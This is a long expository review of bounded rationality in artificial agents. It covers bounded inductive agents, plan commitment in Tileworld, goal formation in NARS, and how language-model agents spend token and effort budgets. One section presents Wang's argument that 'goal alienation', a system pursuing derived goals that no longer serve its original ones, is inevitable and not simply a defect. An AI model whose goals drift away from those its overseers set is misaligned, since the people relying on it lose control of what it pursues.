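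According to *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality*, traditional models usually assume that knowledge or resources are sufficient in some respect. Bounded optimality fits this description because it accounts for the machine's limits but requires a designer who knows the environments. Russell and Subramanian recognise part of this problem. They show that a sorter could learn its networks and their accuracy from examples and come close to the optimum if future letters resemble past ones. They call that assumption too restrictive, and note that an agent's learning may change the situations it later meets.

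The machine may also change. Musslick and Masís argue in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* that learning changes some of the limits on human thinking. With practice, people get better at doing two tasks at once, apparently because their brains come to represent the tasks separately. So the best way to think now depends partly on which limits are worth loosening for later. The formula can treat what a computer learns as part of its running program, but it is much harder to say where the machine ends and the program begins in a brain. This again raises Carr's question of which limits should count.

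Wang's answer is strongest for a system that could meet anything. The courier robot faces a narrower range of situations, because it works in a town, carries parcels and has a known battery. Somebody must also choose settings for NARS, such as the constant in its confidence formula, and it's hard to choose them without some idea of what the system will face. The experiments comparing ONA with Q-learning also used a definite list of environments, including Pong and a frozen lake. Designers can't avoid having some list of environments in mind, but they don't have to treat it as complete.

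### Learning without a list of environments

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard that doesn't require a list of environments but applies only to an agent that makes a long series of decisions. In each round the agent sees some options, chooses one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent also has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and gives a figure for the reward, called its promise. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

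- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the total of rewards minus promises in those tests falls without limit.

Suppose one hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9, but its recommendations always earn 0.6. Each test lowers its total of earned minus predicted reward by 0.3, so after 100 tests the total is −30 and the agent has good reason to ignore it. If another hypothesis predicts 0.6 and its recommendations always earn 0.6, its total stays at 0. The agent can't reject that hypothesis forever, so the agent's own estimate must eventually be at least 0.6. Because the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on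 average.

In Savage's problem of betting on π, an agent chooses in each round between a sure payment of x and a bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it must learn to bet when x is below ½ and take the payment when x is above ½. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this earns 0.625 a round on average, compared with 0.5 for always betting or always taking the payment.

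Oesterheld and colleagues' main theorem is that such an agent exists for any sequence of decisions and rewards, as long as a program can list the hypotheses. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. They also prove that, outside trivial cases, the agent can't run within the same time limit as the hypotheses.

The proof describes how to build the agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and can bid up to its balance. In each round the highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays the amount it promised and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each account also gets a small allowance, so even a hypothesis with a bad record is occasionally tested again.

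One rule that works gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The first hypothesis's total allowance is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing without limit. The allowances for all hypotheses total about 12.3 over those rounds. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed this, so its average overestimate is at most about 0.012 per round.

The theorem also covers environments that respond to the agent's own program. For example, one option might always give a reward of ½, while the other gives 1 if the program would choose the first option and 0 if it would choose the second. An agent that knew everything its beliefs implied would know which option it was going to take, and the other would then be better, so no such agent can consistently choose the best option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the option that always gives ½.

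These guarantees answer part of Wang's objection, because they don't require probabilities for future environments. But they hold only in the limit, so the agent could do badly for its first million decisions and still meet both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could show how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

The theory also leaves out much of what NARS is supposed to do. The agent tries to get the highest reward for the current decision, regardless of the effect on later ones. It must receive a reward after every choice, and the theory doesn't cover how to divide time between several unfinished tasks. Many agents can meet both conditions, since designers can choose different hypotheses and allowances. This is close to Wang's view that several strategies are reasonable and none is best, except that here "reasonable" has an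 exact definition.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about the word "optimal". Russell and Subramanian use it for the best program on a given machine in given environments, and don't claim that any program is best everywhere. Wang and colleagues deny that any strategy is best for every situation a system might face, and this denial is compatible with the mail-sorting results.

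The distinction between optimising and satisficing also depends partly on definitions. Icard scores a program by its results minus a penalty for the resources it uses. If every result above an aspiration level counts as equally good, a satisficing program can be optimal by this score. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt jokingly described this as maximisation "with only constraints and no maximization".

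Wang and Russell also disagree about whether a program designed for a stated set of environments will still do well outside it, which experiments could test. One team could tune a program to a published list of tasks, and another could set up NARS without using the list. A third team would then give both programs tasks new to both, on the same hardware and with too little time to finish them all. If the tuned program usually did better, designers would have good reason to optimise for the situations they can foresee. If it did well on the published list but badly on other tasks, while NARS still did well on them, that would support Wang. The teams would need to repeat this with several lists, because one result might only reflect how well a particular list was chosen.

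A mathematical result about separate tasks that arrive unpredictably and compete for time, the situation NARS is built for, could also help. Russell and Subramanian extend the doubling schedule to a program made of several parts, provided that someone can work out how to divide a known amount of time among them, but they don't extend it to such tasks. If some strategy, run on a machine a few times faster, could always match the best possible results for these tasks, Wang could still say that it wasn't optimal, but most designers would be happy to use it.

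## Whether to keep a goal once it is adopted

When a new task arrives, a system is usually in the middle of something else. The courier robot will deliver very little if it rethinks its whole day every time it gets a message, but if it ignores every message, it may drive to a pharmacy that has just closed. A system can treat an adopted plan as a commitment and keep it unless something important comes up. In NARS, by contrast, goals go on competing after the system has adopted them.

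### Plans as commitments

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that deliberation takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. They propose letting an agent's existing plans limit how much more thinking it has to do. Someone who has decided to go to a meeting this afternoon can stop considering whether to go and just work out how to get there. They can also ignore options that would make them miss it, and plan the rest of the day assuming they will be there.

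In this design, the agent runs a quick test, the compatibility filter, before it deliberates. The filter rejects any new option that conflicts with the agent's plans, and the agent weighs only the options that remain. Suppose the courier robot receives 20 requests. It takes 10 seconds to weigh each request and a tenth of a second to check whether it conflicts with the delivery schedule. Weighing all 20 would take 200 seconds. If only three fit the schedule, checking all 20 and then weighing those three takes 2 + 30 = 32 seconds.

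The filter can make some mistakes and still be useful. It might compare only times and places, and so let through some options that conflict with a plan or block some that don't. But it is only worth having if it takes much less computation than deliberation.

Plans in this design are also partial. An agent can decide to buy a book without deciding which shop to go to or how to pay. A plan to spend all its cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy it. If the agent leaves details open, fewer new options conflict with the plan, and less work is wasted if things change. The agent must still fill in the details in time to carry out the plan.

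### A repair robot changes its mind

An agent can't foresee everything, so the design includes a filter override, a list of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan instead of rejecting a new option that conflicts with it. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off with a new picture tube to fix a faulty display, assuming that the old tube has burned out. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast all the way down.

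1. Rosie notices a new option, which is to turn up the contrast.
2. The compatibility filter would normally reject this, because it conflicts with the plan to replace the tube.
3. The option meets one of the override conditions. Tubes are expensive, for example, so the designer may have told Rosie to reconsider whenever there is another way to fix a display.
4. Rosie compares the two options and finds that turning up the contrast is far cheaper.
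5. It drops the intention to replace the tube and adopts the new one. It is still committed to fixing the display.

Reconsidering was worthwhile here, but it isn't always. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan and bold when it carries on, and they go through six cases:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that the right call? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes |
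| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, thinking took more time than the repair was worth |
| The old tube can be repaired but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube of another type, which is worse | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No, a quick comparison would have paid off |
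| A spare tube that is slightly better but hard to compare | Carries on | Yes, comparing them would have displaced important work |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube, though it would have chosen the better one if it had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because identifying the better tube was not worth the time.

No override can get every case right. If it triggered reconsideration only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip deliberation and simply switch each time. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted deliberation but increases missed opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the sensitivity itself, based on which mistake it notices more often.

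### Choosing what counts as important

The 1988 design doesn't specify what should trigger the override. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* reviews later attempts, beginning with one by Pollack and Marc Ringuette. They built Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes. New holes appear as it works. Their agent reconsiders its target if a new hole is worth more than the current one by a fixed number of points.

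Once it reconsiders, it can rate each hole with a fuller formula:

value = score / (distance from agent to hole + 2 × distance from hole to each tile needed)

Suppose the agent is heading for a 6-point hole 4 squares away. The hole needs one tile, and the nearest is 3 squares from it. A 10-point hole then appears 12 squares away, with the nearest tile 9 squares from it. If the agent reconsiders for any gain of more than 3 points, the 4-point gain triggers the override. The current target rates 6/(4 + 6) = 0.6 and the new one 10/(12 + 18) = 0.33, so the agent keeps its plan after reconsidering, as in Rosie's third case.

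Cariani objects that comparing points suits only an agent that wants the highest score. An agent that needs just 5 more points to reach a target as early as possible should switch to a 5-point hole next to it, even if it is heading for one worth 20. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would fix this, but working that out is most of what deliberation does, so the override would no longer save any effort. Cariani instead proposes reconsidering when an option is good enough on any single feature that the agent can check with almost no effort. In Tileworld, that could be either a hole's score or its distance. This is more general than comparing points, but a designer still has to decide which features to check and what counts as good enough.

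### What happened in Tileworld

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested commitment in a simplified Tileworld. Their agents reconsidered at fixed times rather than through an override. A cautious agent did so at every tick of the simulation's clock, a bold one only after finishing its current plan, and a third at intervals in between. In Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious ones did best when it changed very fast.

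This summary leaves out planning time, which can reverse the result. In a simple model, there is always a hole 10 moves away, and it may vanish before the agent gets there. A bold agent plans once and finds out only when it arrives whether the hole has vanished. A cautious agent plans again before every move and picks a new hole as soon as the old one vanishes. The table gives the average number of holes each agent would fill in the time it takes to make 100 moves.

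| Time to plan | Chance that a hole vanishes during one move | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a move | 1% | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| A tenth of a move | 10% | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| One move | 1% | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| One move | 10% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

When planning is quick, the cautious agent wins in the fast-changing world, as in Cariani's summary. When planning takes as long as moving, it spends half its time planning and loses in both worlds. Its journeys also take almost twice as long, so more holes vanish before it arrives.

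Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a larger experiment with the original filter. The earlier Tileworld gave agents little to deliberate about, so Pollack added fuel that the agent had to top up, stockpiles to build, and extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole's. The experiment compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each of the 154 combinations. Each run lasted long enough for the agent to move 80,000 squares.

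Agents with stronger commitment tended to do better, up to a point, after which more commitment made no difference. Pollack then compared the most and least committed agents. The t-statistic below is the difference between their average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | 1 (slowest) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 (fastest) |
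|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-statistic | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The advantage also rose, peaked and then fell as the world sped up, but it never became negative. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a faster world the agent has more options to consider and less time to do so, so filtering saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so it matters more if the filter hides a good option. In the fastest world both agents scored very badly, which left little room for a difference.

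Cautious agents never overtook committed ones in these tests, unlike in Cariani's summary of the earlier experiment. This could be because Pollack's agents had more to weigh up and so deliberated more slowly, which has the same effect in the model. Even the most committed agent sometimes reconsidered, and Pollack describes its advantage as "not enormous", so the comparison doesn't show that an agent should ignore everything else until it finishes.

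A designer may not know in advance how fast the world will change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge therefore let the agent decide as it goes whether to reconsider its goals. They treat deliberation as a single computation and use Russell and Wefald's formula to compare its value with that of taking the next step of the plan. Their agent did better in Tileworld than agents with fixed levels of commitment. But it had to know facts about how the world changes, such as how often holes appear, and these had to stay the same. Schut and Wooldridge accept that these are demanding assumptions.

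Cariani describes a related version that uses a rough estimate. The agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of new holes it thinks have appeared. It keeps its plan if the result is greater than the distance to its target. If the target is 5 squares away and the average distance is 12, the agent carries on after two new holes (12/2 = 6) and reconsiders after three (12/3 = 4). This is quick to calculate, but it ignores how many points the holes are worth.

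### How NARS forms and weighs goals

NARS does not screen goals before adopting them. A goal here is an event that the system aims to bring about. In *The self-organization of goals*, a section of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes original goals, which come from outside, from derived goals, which the system forms as means to earlier ones. Few original goals can be achieved in a single step, so the system has to derive others by combining a goal with a belief about what would help to achieve it.

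Suppose the courier robot wants a parcel to reach the clinic and believes that taking the hill road will get it there. Both the goal and the belief have a frequency and a confidence, the two measures of evidence described earlier. Say that the goal has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and the belief has 0.9 for both. Under the standard NARS rule for this kind of inference, the frequencies multiply, and the new confidence is the product of all four numbers:

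frequency = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

confidence = 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

These two numbers form a desire-value for taking the hill road. They measure the evidence that taking it would contribute to the system's overall goals, not the evidence that the robot will take it.

Before the robot sets off, NARS combines the new desire-value for the hill road with any that the road already has, because another goal may count against taking it. Suppose that the goal of saving battery power has already given the road a desire-value with a frequency of 0.2 and, again, a confidence of 0.73. If the two values rest on separate evidence, pooling them gives a frequency of 0.55 and a confidence of 0.84. The expectation, which combines frequency and confidence in one number, falls from 0.79 for the parcel alone to 0.54.

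The system adopts an event as a goal only if its desire-value is high enough. With a threshold of 0.6, the parcel goal alone would have led the robot to take the hill road, but the battery goal prevents this. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) uses a constant threshold but suggests that later versions could vary it with the context.

A goal that passes the threshold still has to compete for processing time, and further evidence can change its desire-value at any point. In Bratman's design, news about the battery would have to meet an override condition before the robot reconsidered its route. In NARS, the same news changes the desire-value as soon as the system processes it. The designer doesn't have to list in advance what counts as important, but having already started a plan does little to protect it from reconsideration.

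### When a means outlives its end

NARS treats a derived goal much like any other goal. Hahm and colleagues say that a derived goal is an independent motivation as well as a means to its parent goal, and that the system keeps only a limited record of where it came from. By contrast, a subroutine in conventional software runs only as part of the program that called it and stops when that program stops.

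Wang gives two reasons for letting derived goals become independent of the goals they came from. One is that remembering where each goal came from, and considering it whenever the system works on that goal, would use too many resources. Storage alone seems a weak reason. If NARS made a thousand inferences a second and one in a hundred produced a goal, it would form 36,000 goals an hour, and an ordinary computer could easily store a link for each. Using the links is harder, because a goal may have several parents, each with parents of its own, so dropping one goal could mean checking many others.

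Wang's other reason is that the system couldn't decide what to do from a full record alone. Suppose the robot decides to fetch a trolley to move a heavy parcel, and then someone else delivers the parcel. The trolley may still be useful for other deliveries, so the robot can't tell whether to still fetch it just from knowing why it first wanted it.

As a result, a system may keep pursuing a means after the end it served is gone. The robot may go on fetching trolleys long after it has run out of heavy parcels to move. Pursuing a means can also prevent the system from achieving the end, for example if the robot charges its battery for the trip to the clinic and is still charging when the clinic closes. Wang calls this "goal alienation". The idea builds on what the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1937 called functional autonomy, where an activity that someone took up for one reason becomes a motive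 in itself.

Wang argues that goal alienation, in which a system pursues derived goals that no longer serve the original ones, is inevitable in any truly intelligent system and is not simply a defect. People enjoy music and games that may once have served some other purpose, and many of the best scientists and athletes love the activity itself more than the money or fame. A designer could allow only derived goals that provably agree with the original ones, but the result would be like a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask.

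This argument works against demanding proof, but a system could instead keep links for its most important goals and check them from time to time. These checks would catch some alienated goals, such as the trolley trips, while leaving the system free to find new ways to do things. They would not catch a means that defeats its end because of a false belief, since the link would look sound. Wang recognises that beliefs matter here and concludes that controlling such a system means paying attention to its experience as well as its original goals.

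### Avoiding something without pursuing its opposite

A derived goal can defeat its purpose even when the system has forgotten nothing. In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, Bowen Xu traces one such failure to how NARS users usually tell the system to avoid something. To make it avoid being hurt, for example, they give it the goal "not hurt".

Xu imagines a system with a button and a light. It has this goal and two beliefs:

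- If the light is on and the system presses the button, it usually gets hurt (frequency 0.7).
- If the system presses the button, it usually doesn't get hurt (frequency 0.9).

Both beliefs can be true. If the light is on for one press in seven, and pressing is harmless otherwise, the system gets hurt in 0.7 × 1/7 = 10% of all presses. The system should leave the button alone when the light is on, and it has no reason to press it when the light is off.

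But the system has the goal "not hurt" and the belief that "not hurt" usually follows pressing. It derives the goal of pressing the button by the same kind of inference that led the courier robot to consider the hill road. When the light comes on, the other belief counts against pressing, but its frequency is only 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the belief in favour. The system may therefore press the button to avoid being hurt while the light is on, which is when pressing is likely to hurt it.

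Xu's explanation is that "not hurt" can mean two things. It can mean that the absence of hurt is something to bring about, so whatever leads to it is worth doing. It can also mean that hurt is something to avoid, which is a reason not to cause it but no reason to do things just because they are harmless. The usual notation doesn't distinguish these meanings, so the inference rule applies a different one from the one users intend.

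Xu therefore adds a separate category, the anti-goal, for events to avoid. If A leads to C and C is an anti-goal, then A becomes an anti-goal too. With "hurt" as an anti-goal, the belief about the light gives a strong reason not to press. The other belief, that pressing leads to hurt with a frequency of only 0.1, now gives a very weak reason not to press.

The effect is large if the goal and both beliefs have Xu's confidence of 0.99, the light is certainly on, and the standard rule is applied with the two reasons pooled as in the hill-road example. The desire-value for pressing the button then has a frequency of 0.76 under the old notation and 0.33 with the anti-goal, so with the anti-goal the system should not press it.

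Sometimes a system has to act to avoid harm, for example by turning on a fan to stop a machine overheating. Xu handles this with an operation called "prevent". To conclude that the fan prevents overheating, the system needs evidence both that the machine stays cool with the fan on and that it overheats with the fan off. Preventing the harm can then become an ordinary goal, with turning on the fan as a means of achieving it.

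Xu tested these rules on a small program. In each test, the program chose at random whether to press for 80 cycles, to learn what happened when the light was on, and then acted on what it had derived for another 80.

| Test | What the program learns when the light is on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Act to get food | Pressing brings food | Presses |
| Hold back to avoid hurt | Pressing causes hurt | Does nothing |
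| Act to avoid hurt | Hurt comes unless it presses | Presses |
| Hold back to get food | Food comes unless it presses | Does nothing |

The program behaved as intended in all four tests. These are easy cases, since each has a single goal and a dependable relationship between pressing and the result. None includes the conflicting beliefs that caused the original problem.

Anti-goals may also solve only part of the problem. Suppose food nearly always arrives whether or not the system presses the button. The system still believes that food usually follows pressing, so if food is a goal, it will derive the goal of pressing, which achieves nothing. Anti-goals don't help here, because food is an ordinary goal. Before treating any action as a means, the system would have to compare what happens with and without that action, as it does for "prevent".

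### Commitment or open competition

The main danger of Bratman's approach is that the agent carries on with a plan after the reasons for it no longer hold. The filter hides anything that conflicts with the plan, and the designer has to guess which exceptions will matter. This is manageable in a familiar job, because a courier company knows that early closing times and urgent prescriptions are worth an interruption, but in an unfamiliar job the designer may fail to anticipate the most important exception.

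NARS handles that kind of surprise better, but is more likely to lose track of why it is doing something. Bratman's agent stores its intentions as parts of larger plans, so when a delivery is cancelled, it can look up which errands were only for that delivery. This is practical because it has adopted only a few plans. Hahm and colleagues suggest periodically re-entering goals that fade from NARS. This would restore the robot's goal about the clinic, but wouldn't stop it fetching trolleys.

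The Tileworld results favour commitment, but they concern only the danger of outdated plans. The agents were always scored on the same fixed set of tasks, so none of them could forget what filling a hole was for. The results also don't show how NARS would perform, because the least committed agents lost time by stopping to deliberate about every change, whereas NARS updates its goals in small steps.

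The two approaches can be combined. The courier robot could treat its current delivery as a commitment, with a record of which errands serve it, and let its other goals compete. It would keep links for perhaps a dozen goals instead of thousands. Its designer would still need a rule for when a competing goal is strong enough to interrupt the delivery and, like Rosie's designer, would risk allowing too many interruptions or too few.

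## How language-model agents use limited budgets

The designer of the courier robot has to decide in advance what may interrupt a delivery. Companies face similar decisions with language-model agents, in which a language model works through a task in many steps. At each step, the model writes some reasoning, calls an outside program, for example to search a folder or run a test, and reads the result before choosing the next step. It continues until it writes a final answer or something stops it. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a run on a hard task can last for hours.

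### What an agent can run out of

Suppose a courier company asks an agent to find out why its booking website is slow. The agent uses tokens to reason before it acts, and more on each tool call. Its instructions, reasoning and tool results must all fit in its context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Reading a server log once can add thousands of tokens. When the window fills up, the software has to summarise or drop earlier material, a step called compaction. The company pays for the tokens and for any computers the agent uses to run its tests.

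Compaction loses detail, but it can help an agent on a long task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher and worked more efficiently on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, when two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and compact the conversation.

These resources don't run down at the same rate. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide for developers, works through the case of an agent that has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems:

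| Step | New tokens | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reasons and makes a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| The tool returns 2,800 tokens, and the agent reasons and makes another call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| The tool returns 1,200 tokens, and the agent writes its report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The developer's program resends the whole conversation at every step, but the budget counts each token only once. Over 50 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, an agent uses 50,000 tokens of its budget, while the program resends about 1.2 million tokens of earlier text. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but a developer who watches only the token budget could still misjudge the bill.

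### Who sets the stopping point

The firmest limits come from outside the model. Developers can set a maximum length for each response, and the software cuts the model off at that point, even mid-sentence. Spending limits vary more. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, staff on a company plan share a pool of usage that can run out and later resets. Customers who pay by the token have no hard stop and continue to be charged. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly cap that the organisation chooses for Claude's work in shared Slack channels.

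Within those limits, the model largely decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, from July 2026, explains that Claude judges from each request whether reasoning first would improve the answer and how much reasoning to do. The developer can influence this by choosing one of five effort levels. Anthropic's *Effort* describes this setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

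| Effort level | How much the model reasons before answering | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks | Simple jobs that need a quick, cheap answer |
| Medium | A moderate amount, with none for some simple questions | Jobs that balance speed, cost and quality |
| High | Almost always, and deeply on complex tasks | Difficult reasoning and programming |
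| Extra high | Always, with extended exploration | Runs of more than 30 minutes |
| Max | Always, with no constraint on depth | The hardest problems, when cost doesn't matter |

Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, both released in 2026, default to medium. The effort level affects tool calls as well as reasoning. It also controls how many files the agent reads and how many steps it takes before checking with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*).

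An effort level doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at low effort often does better than earlier models did at extra high, and that Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of reasoning at each level than Sonnet 5 did. It therefore tells developers to try several levels on their own tasks whenever they change models. This testing is much like Dean and Boddy's measurement of a performance profile for a robot's planner, except that the developer's curve has only five points.

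To choose a point on the curve, the developer also has to know what a success is worth. Suppose the developer measures the success rates and costs in the table below. The last three columns give the average net value of a run if success is worth $1, $10 or $50.

| Effort level | Success rate | Cost per run | Worth $1 | Worth $10 | Worth $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.20 | **$0.50** | $6.80 | $34.80 |
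| Medium | 80% | $0.40 | $0.40 | $7.60 | $39.60 |
| High | 86% | $0.80 | $0.06 | **$7.80** | $42.20 |
| Extra high | 88% | $1.60 | −$0.72 | $7.20 | **$42.40** |
| Max | 89% | $3.20 | −$2.31 | $5.70 | $41.30 |

The figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Anthropic describes for Fable 5.2, where high effort gives most of the gain and max often adds little. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, lists matching effort to the task as one of three ways to cut costs without losing performance. The effort setting doesn't account for what the task is worth, so the developer has to estimate that.

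Since March 2026, developers have been able to test a setting that gives Claude a token budget for a whole task and shows it a running count of the tokens left. The setting is meant to help the agent pace itself and, as the budget runs low, summarise its findings instead of stopping halfway through an action. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the agent may exceed it when interrupting its work would be worse. Developers who want a firm limit must also set a maximum response length.

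Anthropic suggests running typical tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each uses, and then setting a budget near the top of that range to start. A developer with a new kind of task has no such records, just as the robot had none for its first smudged label.

### How often agents finish delegated work

OpenAI has published figures for its own staff, who hand research tasks to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents completed a task without human help, grouped by how long the task would have taken a person:

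| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a large improvement in seven months, but the figures don't isolate changes in ability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents.

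Success also falls more slowly with task length than it would if agents were equally likely to fail in every hour of work. In that case, a six-hour task would be like two three-hour tasks in a row, and October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 0.46 × 0.46 = 21% on the longer ones. The agents managed 35%. This may be because researchers delegate long tasks only when they look suitable, or because agents fail some tasks in the first few minutes regardless of length.

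The kind of work matters at least as much. Between August and October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

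None of these rates measures how much of a task an agent completed. If a researcher fixes one line in an agent's otherwise good program, the task presumably doesn't count as unaided, even though the agent did nearly all the work. Conversely, TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

For routine delegation, an agent that succeeds half the time may be less useful than one that succeeds reliably on smaller jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from OpenAI and Google data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

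Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' preference for clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. Such tasks may also make it easier for an agent to stop at the right point. An agent that has to make a program pass a set of tests can run them to check whether it has finished, but one that has to find out why a website is slow may find one cause without establishing whether there are others.

### Thinking on after the answer is settled

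An agent wastes part of its budget if it keeps reasoning when this no longer changes its answer. In five rounds of informal tests on Claude Fable 5, Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* found that every effort level solved the same problems by the same method. The extra time at higher levels went into re-checking and caveats. These were one user's problems, and the lowest level may have been enough for all of them, so the tests don't show that extra effort is useless on harder ones.

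In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested more carefully whether training can teach a model when to stop. In their medical test, a model playing a doctor asked a simulated patient 20 questions. After each answer, a separate small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, read the conversation so far and decided whether the doctor had asked enough. If it chose to stop, another model gave a diagnosis.

To train the stopping model, Liu and colleagues built pairs of conversations that were identical except for the last question and answer:

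1. They looked for a point where one answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. The right decision after that answer was to stop.
2. They replaced that question and answer with a less useful one, which left the chance of a correct diagnosis below 30%. The right decision was now to continue.
3. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write an explanation of each decision, and trained the stopping model to give such an explanation before deciding.

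Both conversations in a pair have the same number of questions, so the model can't get both right by counting.

This matters because a model otherwise seems to learn to stop based on the length of the conversation. In three conversations the researchers examined closely, the untrained model was unlikely to stop, no matter what the patient had told the doctor. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whether or not it contained the decisive answer. Models trained on the pairs were most likely to stop just after that answer.

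The trained model also led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on 200 skin-disease cases unlike those in its training. The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples both did worse than the rule on these cases, so a developer would have done better to fix the number of questions than to let either model decide when to stop.

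Even the full method was unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell sufficient conversations from insufficient ones. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 85%, but adding the explanations lowered it to 66%. They argue that the explanations still help the model generalise, because a simple classifier using the model's internal state reached 77% on new conversations when training included explanations and 65% when it did not. But this test had only about 30 conversations, too few to establish a difference of that size.

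Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems to decide when Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, should stop reasoning and answer. On problems from AIME 2025, an American competition, this gave more correct answers with fewer tokens than letting Qwen3-1.7B reason as usual, so some of the reasoning it cut had been making the answers less accurate. They report that earlier methods, which penalise long reasoning or allow only short reasoning, adapt poorly to unfamiliar problems.

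Both experiments used models that are tiny by 2026 standards, and in both a separate decision-maker chose when to stop. They show that a model can learn to recognise when it has enough information, but not how well the largest current agents do so.

### Giving up with budget left

Stopping too soon is harder to study, because an outsider can't always tell whether more work would have helped. *InnovatorBench* gives agents 20 tasks from AI research, such as filtering training data or designing a reward. According to a summary of the paper, agents built on Claude 4, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 handled much of the programming but often failed at decisions that play out over a long run, partly because they were impatient and managed resources poorly. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more patient.

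Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or to skip a search or a check. The developer may not notice a skipped check if the answer looks right.

An agent can also stop by accident. Late in a long session, Claude Fable 5 occasionally states its next step and then ends its turn without taking it. Anthropic advises developers to instruct the agent to ask a question when it really needs an answer, "rather than ending on a promise".

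Whether an agent is right to stop early can be hard to judge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model, and the benchmark to match was a method published by human researchers. One agent, Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen that method in its training data and tried to implement it, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The method does work, so in hindsight giving up was a mistake.

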